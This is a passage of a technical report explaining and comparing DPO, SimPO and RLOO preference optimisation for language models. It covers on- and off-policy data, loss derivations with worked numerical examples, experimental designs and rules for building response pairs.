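# Off-policy and on-policy preference optimisation: DPO, SimPO and RLOO compared on the same prompts and responses

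## What does it mean for preference training to be on-policy or off-policy?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. It raises the probability of responses that people or a scoring model rate higher, and lowers the probability of those they rate lower. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), simple preference optimisation (SimPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) are three methods for doing this. DPO dates from 2023, and the other two, as methods for language models, from 2024. DPO and SimPO usually learn from stored pairs of responses, one better than the other. RLOO learns from groups of responses that the model writes during training, each with a numerical score. Any comparison of the three depends heavily on where the responses come from, and the usual terms for this are "on-policy" and "off-policy". Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch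 of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards.

### From a pretrained model to a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $m$ tokens is the product of these steps:

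$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

A model with fixed weights therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that gives probabilities to actions, so the language model is a policy. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is much simpler than the usual one. The prompt is the situation, the complete response is the action, and a single reward for that response ends the episode. Every update to the weights changes the policy $\pi$ a little, so a training run passes through a long series of policies.

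Preference optimisation is usually the third stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate good responses to prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) compares the data for SFT and preference optimisation using the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The SFT dataset contains one good answer, a polite apology with a new date. The preference dataset also contains a bad answer, which advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. These datasets were fairly small at first. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT,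 33,000 prompts with comparisons, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

A preference pair shows only which of two responses won, while numerical scores also show by how much. One scorer can supply both. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored several responses to each prompt with a reward model, which outputs a numerical score. They passed the raw scores to GRPO, a close relative of RLOO, and gave DPO only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. Converting the scores to a pair discards the margin between them, and standard DPO, as Lambert points out, gives every pair equal weight whether the win was narrow or wide.

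Going the other way, from pairs to scores, takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a judge who perceives each reward plus an independent random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Those scores are never unique, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt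 leaves the differences, and so the probabilities, unchanged. The formula also can't represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because no single list of scores can produce them.

### The shared objective

Given a reward, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses score highly on average. On its own that aim is dangerous, because the scorer is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under enough pressure drifts towards text that the scorer overrates. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that training started from:

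$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

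This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with high rewards. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$. Computing this policy directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so training has to approach it step by step. RLOO does this by sampling and scoring responses, while DPO turns the formula for the optimal policy into a loss on pairs of responses. SimPO keeps the general shape of DPO's loss but drops the reference model, so it also aims to favour better responses but has no explicit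 KL penalty.

The expectation in the objective is over responses $y\sim\pi$ sampled from the policy being trained. A method that estimates this expectation directly must sample from that policy, and sample again whenever the policy changes.

### Two distinctions that often run together

"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe which model wrote the responses. Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version of the policy. "Offline" and "online" describe when the responses are collected. Offline training uses responses gathered before it starts, while online training gathers new ones as it runs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, also separate the two distinctions, calling them related but not identical.

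The literature uses these terms more loosely. A survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, lists DPO under "offline methods" and its iterative version under "on-policy methods", as if these were opposites. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the methods it discusses collect data in batches and may mix on-policy and off-policy data, but uses "on-policy" as shorthand. Lambert reports an even looser usage from the period of Tülu 3, an open training recipe of late 2024, when preference data counted as "on-policy" if *some* of the responses came from the model in training, within a larger mixture from other models.

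Both online and offline training can be on-policy or off-policy. The preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, pair a chosen response from a large Qwen 3 model with a rejected one from a very small Qwen 3 model, so training on them is offline and off-policy. RLOO in its ordinary form is online and on-policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) includes a run that is online but mostly off-policy. It generates responses only four times in 4,096 updates, so each batch is used for 1,024 updates.

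Training can be both offline and on-policy, but only for a single update. Suppose a developer samples a response pool, a stored set of several scored responses to each prompt, from the SFT model, and then starts preference optimisation from that same model. The pool is on-policy for the first update, but that update changes the policy, so the pool is off-policy from then on. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, call a response sampled at round $k$ on-policy if training uses it at round $k$ and off-policy if training uses it later. With 120,000 prompts and, say, 128 prompts per update, one pass takes about 940 updates, and only the first is strictly on-policy.

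How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves from the model that generated the pool. If the SFT model generated the pool and is also the reference model, the KL divergence in the objective measures that distance, so a strong penalty also limits how stale the pool becomes. Lanchantin and colleagues vary staleness by copying the current weights into the response-generating model every $s$ updates. Setting $s=1$ gives fully online training and $s=\infty$ gives offline training, with values such as 5, 10 and 100 in between.

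A stale pool contains the old policy's mistakes, so it may lack mistakes that only the new policy makes. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, gives an example. Training can produce a model that sometimes never stops writing. The developers sampled pairs from the current policy and automatically counted any response caught in an endless loop as the loser. A pool collected before the fault appeared would have contained no such responses.

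DPO can train on responses from any source, so it suits stored data, but the source still affects what the model learns. Cheng and colleagues make this point about their own loss, which also doesn't depend on which model wrote a response. The target for each response is the same regardless of its source, but the source determines which responses appear in training and how often.

Neither DPO nor group-based reinforcement learning (the family of RLOO and GRPO) has displaced the other in published recipes. DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO prominent in early 2025 for problems whose answers a program can check. *Ministral 3* uses SFT and then online DPO for its instruction-following models, and adds GRPO between the two for its reasoning models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model that also places DPO after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with online pairs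 for the 8-billion-parameter version and both offline and online pairs for the 70-billion one. Amazon's recipe in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has no DPO stage and instead follows SFT with a series of reinforcement-learning stages, the last of which is for open-ended preferences.

### Three experiments under one description

"We compared the methods on the same prompts and the same response pool" can describe any of three experiments, which answer different questions. The letters below refer to the same experiments throughout the report.

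| Design | DPO and SimPO train on | RLOO trains on | What differs between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | the stored pool | the same stored pool | the loss |
| (b) | the stored pool | fresh responses to the same prompts, from the same scorer's point of view | the loss, the freshness of the responses, and usually how many the scorer has rated |
| (c) | fresh responses | fresh responses | the loss |

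*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a model example of design (a). The NVIDIA team sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from one SFT model and scored them all with one large reward model. They treated that reward model as the ground-truth judge, so its preferences defined success. They then trained with DPO, with SimPO and with a leave-one-out loss that amounts to RLOO when the responses are fresh. Because the pool of responses was fixed, differences in the results come from the loss and from the information it uses from the pool. DPO and SimPO used only the order of the best response and a random other one, whereas the leave-one-out loss also used the numerical scores.

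Design (a) can't show how well RLOO performs as people actually run it. If the leave-one-out loss does badly on stored responses, that may be because it needs fresh ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) left policy-gradient losses, the family that includes RLOO, out of *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* for a similar reason: these methods assume on-policy samples by design, and it was unclear how to run them offline. The ranking from design (a) might also change if the stored responses came from a different model.

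Design (b) is closer to the choice a developer faces, since it runs each method in its usual form. Sun and colleagues also made this comparison, with RLOO drawing four fresh responses per prompt. Design (b) can show which combination of method and data does better, but not why. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) had already separated two possible sources of benefit: sampling from the current policy, and using a loss that actively lowers the probability of bad responses. Design (b) can change both at once. It also changes the amount of feedback. At four responses per prompt, RLOO needs 480,000 new scores for each pass over 120,000 prompts, while a second pass of DPO over its pool needs none.

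Using the same scorer in design (b) requires that scorer to still be available when training starts, because new responses need new scores. This is true of a reward model or a program that checks answers. With a dataset of human choices, however, someone must first train a reward model on the stored pairs, and RLOO then optimises that model's scores, including its errors. Sun and colleagues warn that the advantage of online training then depends on how good the learned reward model is. Tang and colleagues worked under this stricter condition, starting both online and offline training from the same human comparisons. Results from one of these two versions of design (b) are poor evidence about the other.

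The clearest example of design (c) is the study by Lanchantin and colleagues, who ran online DPO and GRPO from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same source of rewards. Their GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation, which makes it very close to RLOO. They did not test SimPO. The two runs use "the same fresh samples" only in a loose sense, because after one update the two losses have produced different policies, and each run then generates its own responses. The runs share the prompts, the scorer and the sampling rule. Design (c) can therefore show which loss makes better use of on-policy data, including how each loss affects the data it later trains on. It cannot show how much fresh data helps, or whether the benefit justifies the GPUs needed to generate it, which were 8 of 40 in the single-task runs.

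To measure the effect of using fresh responses, an experimenter has to keep the loss fixed and change only the source of the responses. Tang and colleagues did this with IPO, a loss on pairs of responses that is related to DPO, keeping its settings identical and switching only between stored and fresh responses. Design (a) compares losses on stored responses, and design (c) compares them on fresh ones. Design (b) changes both the loss and the source, comparing DPO on stored responses with RLOO on fresh ones. The gap it measures can't be split into the effects of each change without also testing DPO on fresh responses, RLOO on stored ones, or both.

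## How do DPO and SimPO learn from a pair of responses?

DPO and SimPO both train on a prompt $x$ with two responses, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Each method scores a response using the probabilities the policy gives it, so neither loss contains a separate reward model. This score is called the implicit reward, and training pushes the winner's score above the loser's. DPO compares the policy's probability with the reference model's, while SimPO uses only the policy's probability, averaged over tokens.

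In this section's example, a pool holds four responses to a prompt, with scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the best and worst form the training pair. Under the starting model, the best response has a log-probability of −96 over 120 tokens, and the worst has −42 over 60 tokens. These are natural logarithms, and such low values are normal for whole responses. The average per token is −0.8 for the best and −0.7 for the worst, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 45% and 50%. Before training, the model therefore gives slightly higher probabilities to the tokens of the worse response.

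### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the shared objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty. Its optimal policy, which the previous section gave without proof, follows in a few lines. Every formula in this section concerns a single prompt, so the notation leaves out $x$, and $\pi(y)$ stands for $\pi(y\mid x)$. Write the KL divergence as an average and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

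$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses don't sum to 1. Dividing it by that sum, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one. Call the result $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes

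$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

$Z$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy being trained, $\pi$. Training can therefore change only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The next step is to run this formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

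$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

This expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. $Z$, which is infeasible to compute, is still in the way. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

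DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and searches for the model weights $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. With the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

This is the standard loss for training a reward model on pairs, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward model's output.

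Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can express all the preferences that a separate reward model can, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model and share an optimal policy. Every family of such rewards contains exactly one member of this form.

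### What one DPO update does

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The factor in front of the brackets is the pair's weight. Its sigmoid part is the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards. It is close to 1 when the loser is far ahead, 0.5 at a tie, and close to 0 when the winner is far ahead, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the same updates can make the model's output degenerate. In one example, a summary of a Reddit post degenerated into the word "when"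 repeated over and over.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so DPO gives every token in both responses the same weight, positive for the best response and negative for the worst. At the first update the policy is still a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the sigmoid is 0.5, and with $\beta=0.1$ the weight is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ per token. The scores, the lengths and the log-probabilities of −96 and −42 don't affect this weight, and every other pair in the dataset also starts at 0.05. The lengths do affect the total weight summed over tokens, which in magnitude is 6.0 for the best response and 3.0 for the worst. *SteadyThought* (2026) makes the general point that DPO's log-ratios add up token by token, so the strength of the signal depends on how long the responses are.

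Suppose a few updates later the best response's log-probability has risen from −96 to −93 and the worst response's has fallen from −42 to −45. Their implicit rewards are now $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, and the weight has dropped to about 0.035.

### What β controls, and where the reward gap goes

$\beta$ scales the log-ratios into implicit rewards, so an implicit reward gap of 1 requires a difference of $1/\beta$ between the two log-ratios. At $\beta=0.1$ that difference is 10, the 22,000-fold shift in odds from the previous section. At $\beta=0.5$ it is 2, or about a 7-fold shift. A larger $\beta$ therefore gives a larger gradient at first, but the gradient shrinks after a much smaller change in the log-ratios, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

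Lambert describes $\beta$ as fixing the KL distance in advance, because DPO steps towards the exact optimum for that value. This holds only if the preference data imply a finite reward gap, and pairs built from scores usually don't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 1.0 and 0.1 mean that the better response wins 71% of the time. If a noisy judge compared the two responses repeatedly, 29% of the labels would favour the worse one, and the DPO loss would reach its minimum at an implicit reward gap of exactly 0.9. A scorer that always picks the higher number gives only one label, which amounts to a 100% win rate. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap grows. Azar and colleagues proved this in 2023, and *SLIME* (2026) explains that with deterministic preferences the implicit reward tends to infinity and the KL constraint becomes ineffective. IPO, the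 alternative Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed target, so overshooting the target also raises the loss.

A real run stops after a finite number of updates, so how far the policy moves depends on their number and the learning rate as well as on $\beta$.

The size of the reward gap is also lost, because the scores are used only to choose the winner. DPO would make the same update if the two responses had scored 0.41 and 0.40 instead of 1.0 and 0.1.

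### SimPO's implicit reward

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) object in *SimPO* that DPO trains an implicit reward measured relative to a reference model, whereas the finished policy generates text without one. In the example, after the few updates described above, DPO's implicit rewards are in the right order, but the policy's average log-probability per token is still higher for the worst response (−0.75) than for the best (−0.775). Meng and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in about half of the training pairs that their DPO model had ordered correctly.

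DPO's objective doesn't require the better response to be more probable than the worse one, and whether that is a fault depends on the aim. In the example, the best response is twice as long as the worst, which is the main reason its log-probability starts 54 lower. With a reward gap of 0.9 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy reduces this difference by 9, to 45, so the better response as a whole is still far less likely. DPO is designed to improve on the reference model by the right amount, while SimPO is designed to produce a policy whose average log-probability ranks the responses correctly. Some decoding methods use this average to choose between candidate texts.

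SimPO's implicit reward is that average times a constant, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The loss puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula with a target margin $\gamma>0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(y_w)-r_{\text{SimPO}}(y_l)-\gamma\big)$$

SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies an average over tokens, whereas DPO's multiplies a sum, so typical values are 2 to 2.5 for SimPO and 0.1 for DPO.

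Dividing by length makes up for part of what the reference model did. In DPO, a long response has a low log-probability under both models, and the ratio cancels most of that effect. Without a reference model, the raw sums of −96 and −42 would enter the loss directly. Most of that difference comes from length, because two responses with the same average of −0.75 per token would have sums of −90 and −45. To rank the longer response higher, training would have to raise the probability of long text in general. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalisation, the model produced long, repetitive answers. On held-out data, they found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, so DPO's reference model only partly corrects for length.

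SimPO also has a derivation similar to DPO's, which came later. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaces the KL penalty in the objective with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. The reward becomes $\alpha\log\pi$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels as before. The result is DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The derivation doesn't produce the division by length or the margin, which Çağatan and Akgün call practical additions.

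### The same pair under both losses

SimPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's, except that each response's part carries a factor of one over its length:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\Big]$$

$m$ is the expression inside the sigmoid of the loss. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the values Meng and colleagues used for one of their Llama 3 models, the example gives $m=2(-0.8)-2(-0.7)-1=-1.2$. The sigmoid of $-m=1.2$ is 0.77, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1.54. SimPO divides that amount among the 120 tokens of the best response and, separately, among the 60 tokens of the worst.

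| At the first update | DPO (β = 0.1) | SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value inside the sigmoid | 0 | −1.2 |
| Weight on each token of the best response | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Weight on each token of the worst response | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Total over the best response | 6.0 | 1.54 |
| Total over the worst response | 3.0 | 1.54 |

DPO gives every token the same weight, so the longer response has more total weight. SimPO gives both responses the same total weight and splits it evenly among each response's tokens, so each token in the shorter response gets more. In this pair the losing response is shorter, so SimPO pushes each of its tokens down twice as hard as it pushes each of the winner's tokens up.

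DPO starts every pair at zero, regardless of the probabilities the model gives the two responses. SimPO starts from the difference between their average log-probabilities, which here slightly favours the rejected response (−0.2), and then subtracts the margin. If the two averages had been swapped, $m$ would have started at −0.8 and the weights would have been about 10% smaller.

The overall size of the weights has little effect on how fast each method learns. Both usually run with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, so a constant factor mostly cancels out. The relative weights between tokens and between pairs matter more, as does how the weights change during training. At log-probabilities of −93 and −45, DPO's weight has fallen by 29%, whereas SimPO's weights have fallen by only about 4%, because the pair is still far short of the margin.

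### The margin

The margin sets a target lead of $\gamma/\beta$ for the winner. In the example, the target is an average of 0.5 per token, which makes the winner's typical token about 1.65 times as probable as the loser's. The loss keeps pushing beyond this target, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes it as pushing until the winner gets there. When the lead is exactly $\gamma/\beta$, the sigmoid is 0.5, so the gradient keeps half of its maximum weight, which fades only as the lead grows further. SimPO's loss has no minimum at any finite lead, the same problem DPO has with deterministic labels.

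DPO turns out to have a margin of its own. Meng and colleagues rearrange its loss so that the reference model's terms stand where $\gamma$ stands in SimPO:

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

For the example pair this is $0.1\times(-96+42)=-5.4$. The reference model gives the short response a much higher probability, so DPO allows the winner to remain well behind in raw log-probability. SimPO requires the same margin for every pair, however unlikely the winner was at the start. Çağatan and Akgün argue that this fixed margin is a fair substitute. The reference model's log-ratio stayed within a narrow range when they trained a small model, Pythia 1B, with DPO. But their measurements are averages over batches, which can be steady even when individual pairs vary widely.

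Choosing $\gamma$ takes trial and error. Meng and colleagues settled on values from 0.3 to 1.6 for their four main models, and later used $\beta=10$ with $\gamma=3$ on pairs from a stronger reward model. As they raised $\gamma$, the implicit reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the model's writing improved at first and then got worse.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trace part of the difficulty to $\beta$, which does more than scale the reward. A large $\beta$ gives almost no weight to pairs that are already well separated and pushes harder on pairs in the wrong order, and these two effects can't be adjusted separately. The researchers also argue that the right $\gamma$ depends on how far apart the responses in the data are. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised a model's win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on pairs with small gaps, but barely changed it on pairs with large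 gaps (31.5% to 30.2%). However, $\beta$ was 2 for the small-gap pairs and 10 for the large-gap pairs, which weakens the comparison. The target lead $\gamma/\beta$ therefore fell from 3 to 0.5 on the small-gap pairs and from 0.6 to 0.1 on the others. Since a log-probability can't exceed zero, a lead of 3 is possible only if the loser's typical token falls below 5% probability. The 3.2% win rate may reflect that extreme target more than the kind of data.

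### Training without an anchor

SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting model, and Meng and colleagues concede that in principle training could reach a low loss while ruining the model. They nevertheless measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to retain what they have learned. Their learning rates ran from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, against 2 × 10⁻⁵ for their supervised stage. They also trained for only one pass over the pairs, after trying up to three, which serves as a crude form of early stopping. The DPO runs in the same study used the same range of learning rates and a single pass, but DPO also has a reference model, while SimPO relies on these precautions alone.

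One experiment by Çağatan and Akgün suggests that fixed data also help keep SimPO stable. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with RLOO, using either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus, the online counterpart of SimPO's objective. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs with a KL penalty were stable. The runs with an entropy bonus over-optimised at every size, meaning that training raised the reward model's score but made the responses worse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a twentieth of that rate. They argue that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus grows as the policy makes its responses less probable, which rewards the drift. They ran each setting only once, on one task, and tested the objective behind SimPO rather than SimPO itself. Still, the results give a reason not to expect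 SimPO's stability on stored pairs to carry over to online training.

Dropping the reference model saves memory, but estimates of how much vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, the size of one frozen copy at one or two bytes per parameter. Lambert says a simple implementation of DPO doubles the memory. Meng and colleagues, training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs, measured about 10% less peak memory and 20% less run time than with ordinary DPO. The measured memory saving is plausible because a common set-up keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the trained model's weights, gradients and optimiser records, but only 2 for the frozen copy.

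When DPO trains on stored pairs, it doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory either. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and unload the model before training starts. SimPO therefore saves memory only compared with DPO runs that keep the reference model loaded. If responses are generated during training, their log-probabilities can't be computed in advance, so DPO needs the reference model throughout.

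### From a pool to pairs

Both losses need pairs, but a pool contains several scored responses per prompt, so we need a rule for choosing which ones to compare. The three usual rules select different pairs from the four example responses.

| Rule | Pairs per prompt | Average score gap | Responses left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 0.9 | the two in the middle |
| Best against random | 1 | 0.6 | two of the three below the best |
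| All pairs | 6 | 0.5 | none |

Pairing the best response with the worst is the most common method. Meng and colleagues applied it to five responses per prompt for their instruction-tuned models. It gives the clearest contrast, and so the fewest wrongly labelled pairs, but the policy learns nothing about the responses scoring 0.7 and 0.4. The policy also sees only the worst response to each prompt as an example of what to avoid.

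The best-against-random rule, which Sun and colleagues used for their 120,000 prompts, draws losers from the whole range below the best response. These losers are more typical of what the model writes, but they tend to be closer in quality to the winner, so more pairs are mislabelled. The rule can also train the model away from above-average responses. The response scoring 0.7 is better than the group's average of 0.55, but it is the loser in every pair that includes it, so training pushes its probability down.

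Using all pairs keeps the complete ranking of the responses but loses the distances between their scores. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and used all six pairs from each set. This adds only modest computation, because their code calculates each response's log-probability once and reuses it in every pair. At the first DPO update, the weights from the six pairs partly cancel. The best response wins three comparisons, the second wins two and loses one, the third wins one and loses two, and the last loses all three, which leaves net weights per token of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. These are proportional to each score's distance from the group average, but only because the example's scores are evenly spaced. Scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 would give the same four weights, even though the second response would then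 be nearly as bad as the last.

A pair of responses with a smaller gap in scores can train a better model than the pair with the widest gap. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairs with very close scores gave poor results. The best results came when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the minimum. Pairing the maximum with the minimum produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, and they suspect overfitting.

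This finding is only weak evidence against pairing the best response with the worst in small pools. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 200 lies on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest of five only about 1.2 below. Xiao and colleagues themselves recommend using the best response in the entire pool as the winner and the lowest of five random draws as the loser. They call this loser a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, although it is usually much closer to the mean.

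Some prompts produce no usable pair. *BEACON* (2025) describes a pipeline that samples 16 responses per prompt and drops the prompt if all 16 score the same, since there is then no winner. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, describes a stricter filter. The developers sampled four responses per prompt, had another model score them, and paired the best with the worst. They then discarded any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep DPO from learning length instead of quality. This filter handles length in the data, whereas SimPO handles it in the loss. It also removes every prompt whose best answer needs to be much longer than its worst. The example pair, at 120 tokens against 60, would have been removed.

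## How does RLOO learn from a group of responses, and can it use stored ones?

RLOO samples a group of K responses to a prompt, scores them all, and compares each score with the average of the others. Training raises the probability of responses that beat this average and lowers the probability of the rest. Unlike DPO, which derives its loss from the formula for the optimal policy, RLOO estimates from its samples how a small change in the weights would change the expected reward. This estimate is right on average only if the responses come from the current policy, so RLOO needs a correction to use stored responses, and without one it becomes a different algorithm.

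### From expected reward to an update

The formulas again leave out the prompt. A policy's expected reward is $J=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too long to compute. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns its gradient into an average over responses that the policy writes:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

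REINFORCE, a method from 1992, estimates this average from a few sampled responses. The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning would move the weights to imitate $y$. REINFORCE therefore trains the model to imitate its own responses in proportion to their rewards, and moves it away from those with negative rewards.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, put the KL penalty inside the reward:

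$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so maximising the average of $R$ is the same as maximising the shared objective. Because $R$ depends on the weights, the gradient has an extra term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$. This term is zero because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$ is the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, and that sum is always 1. RLOO can therefore treat $R$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

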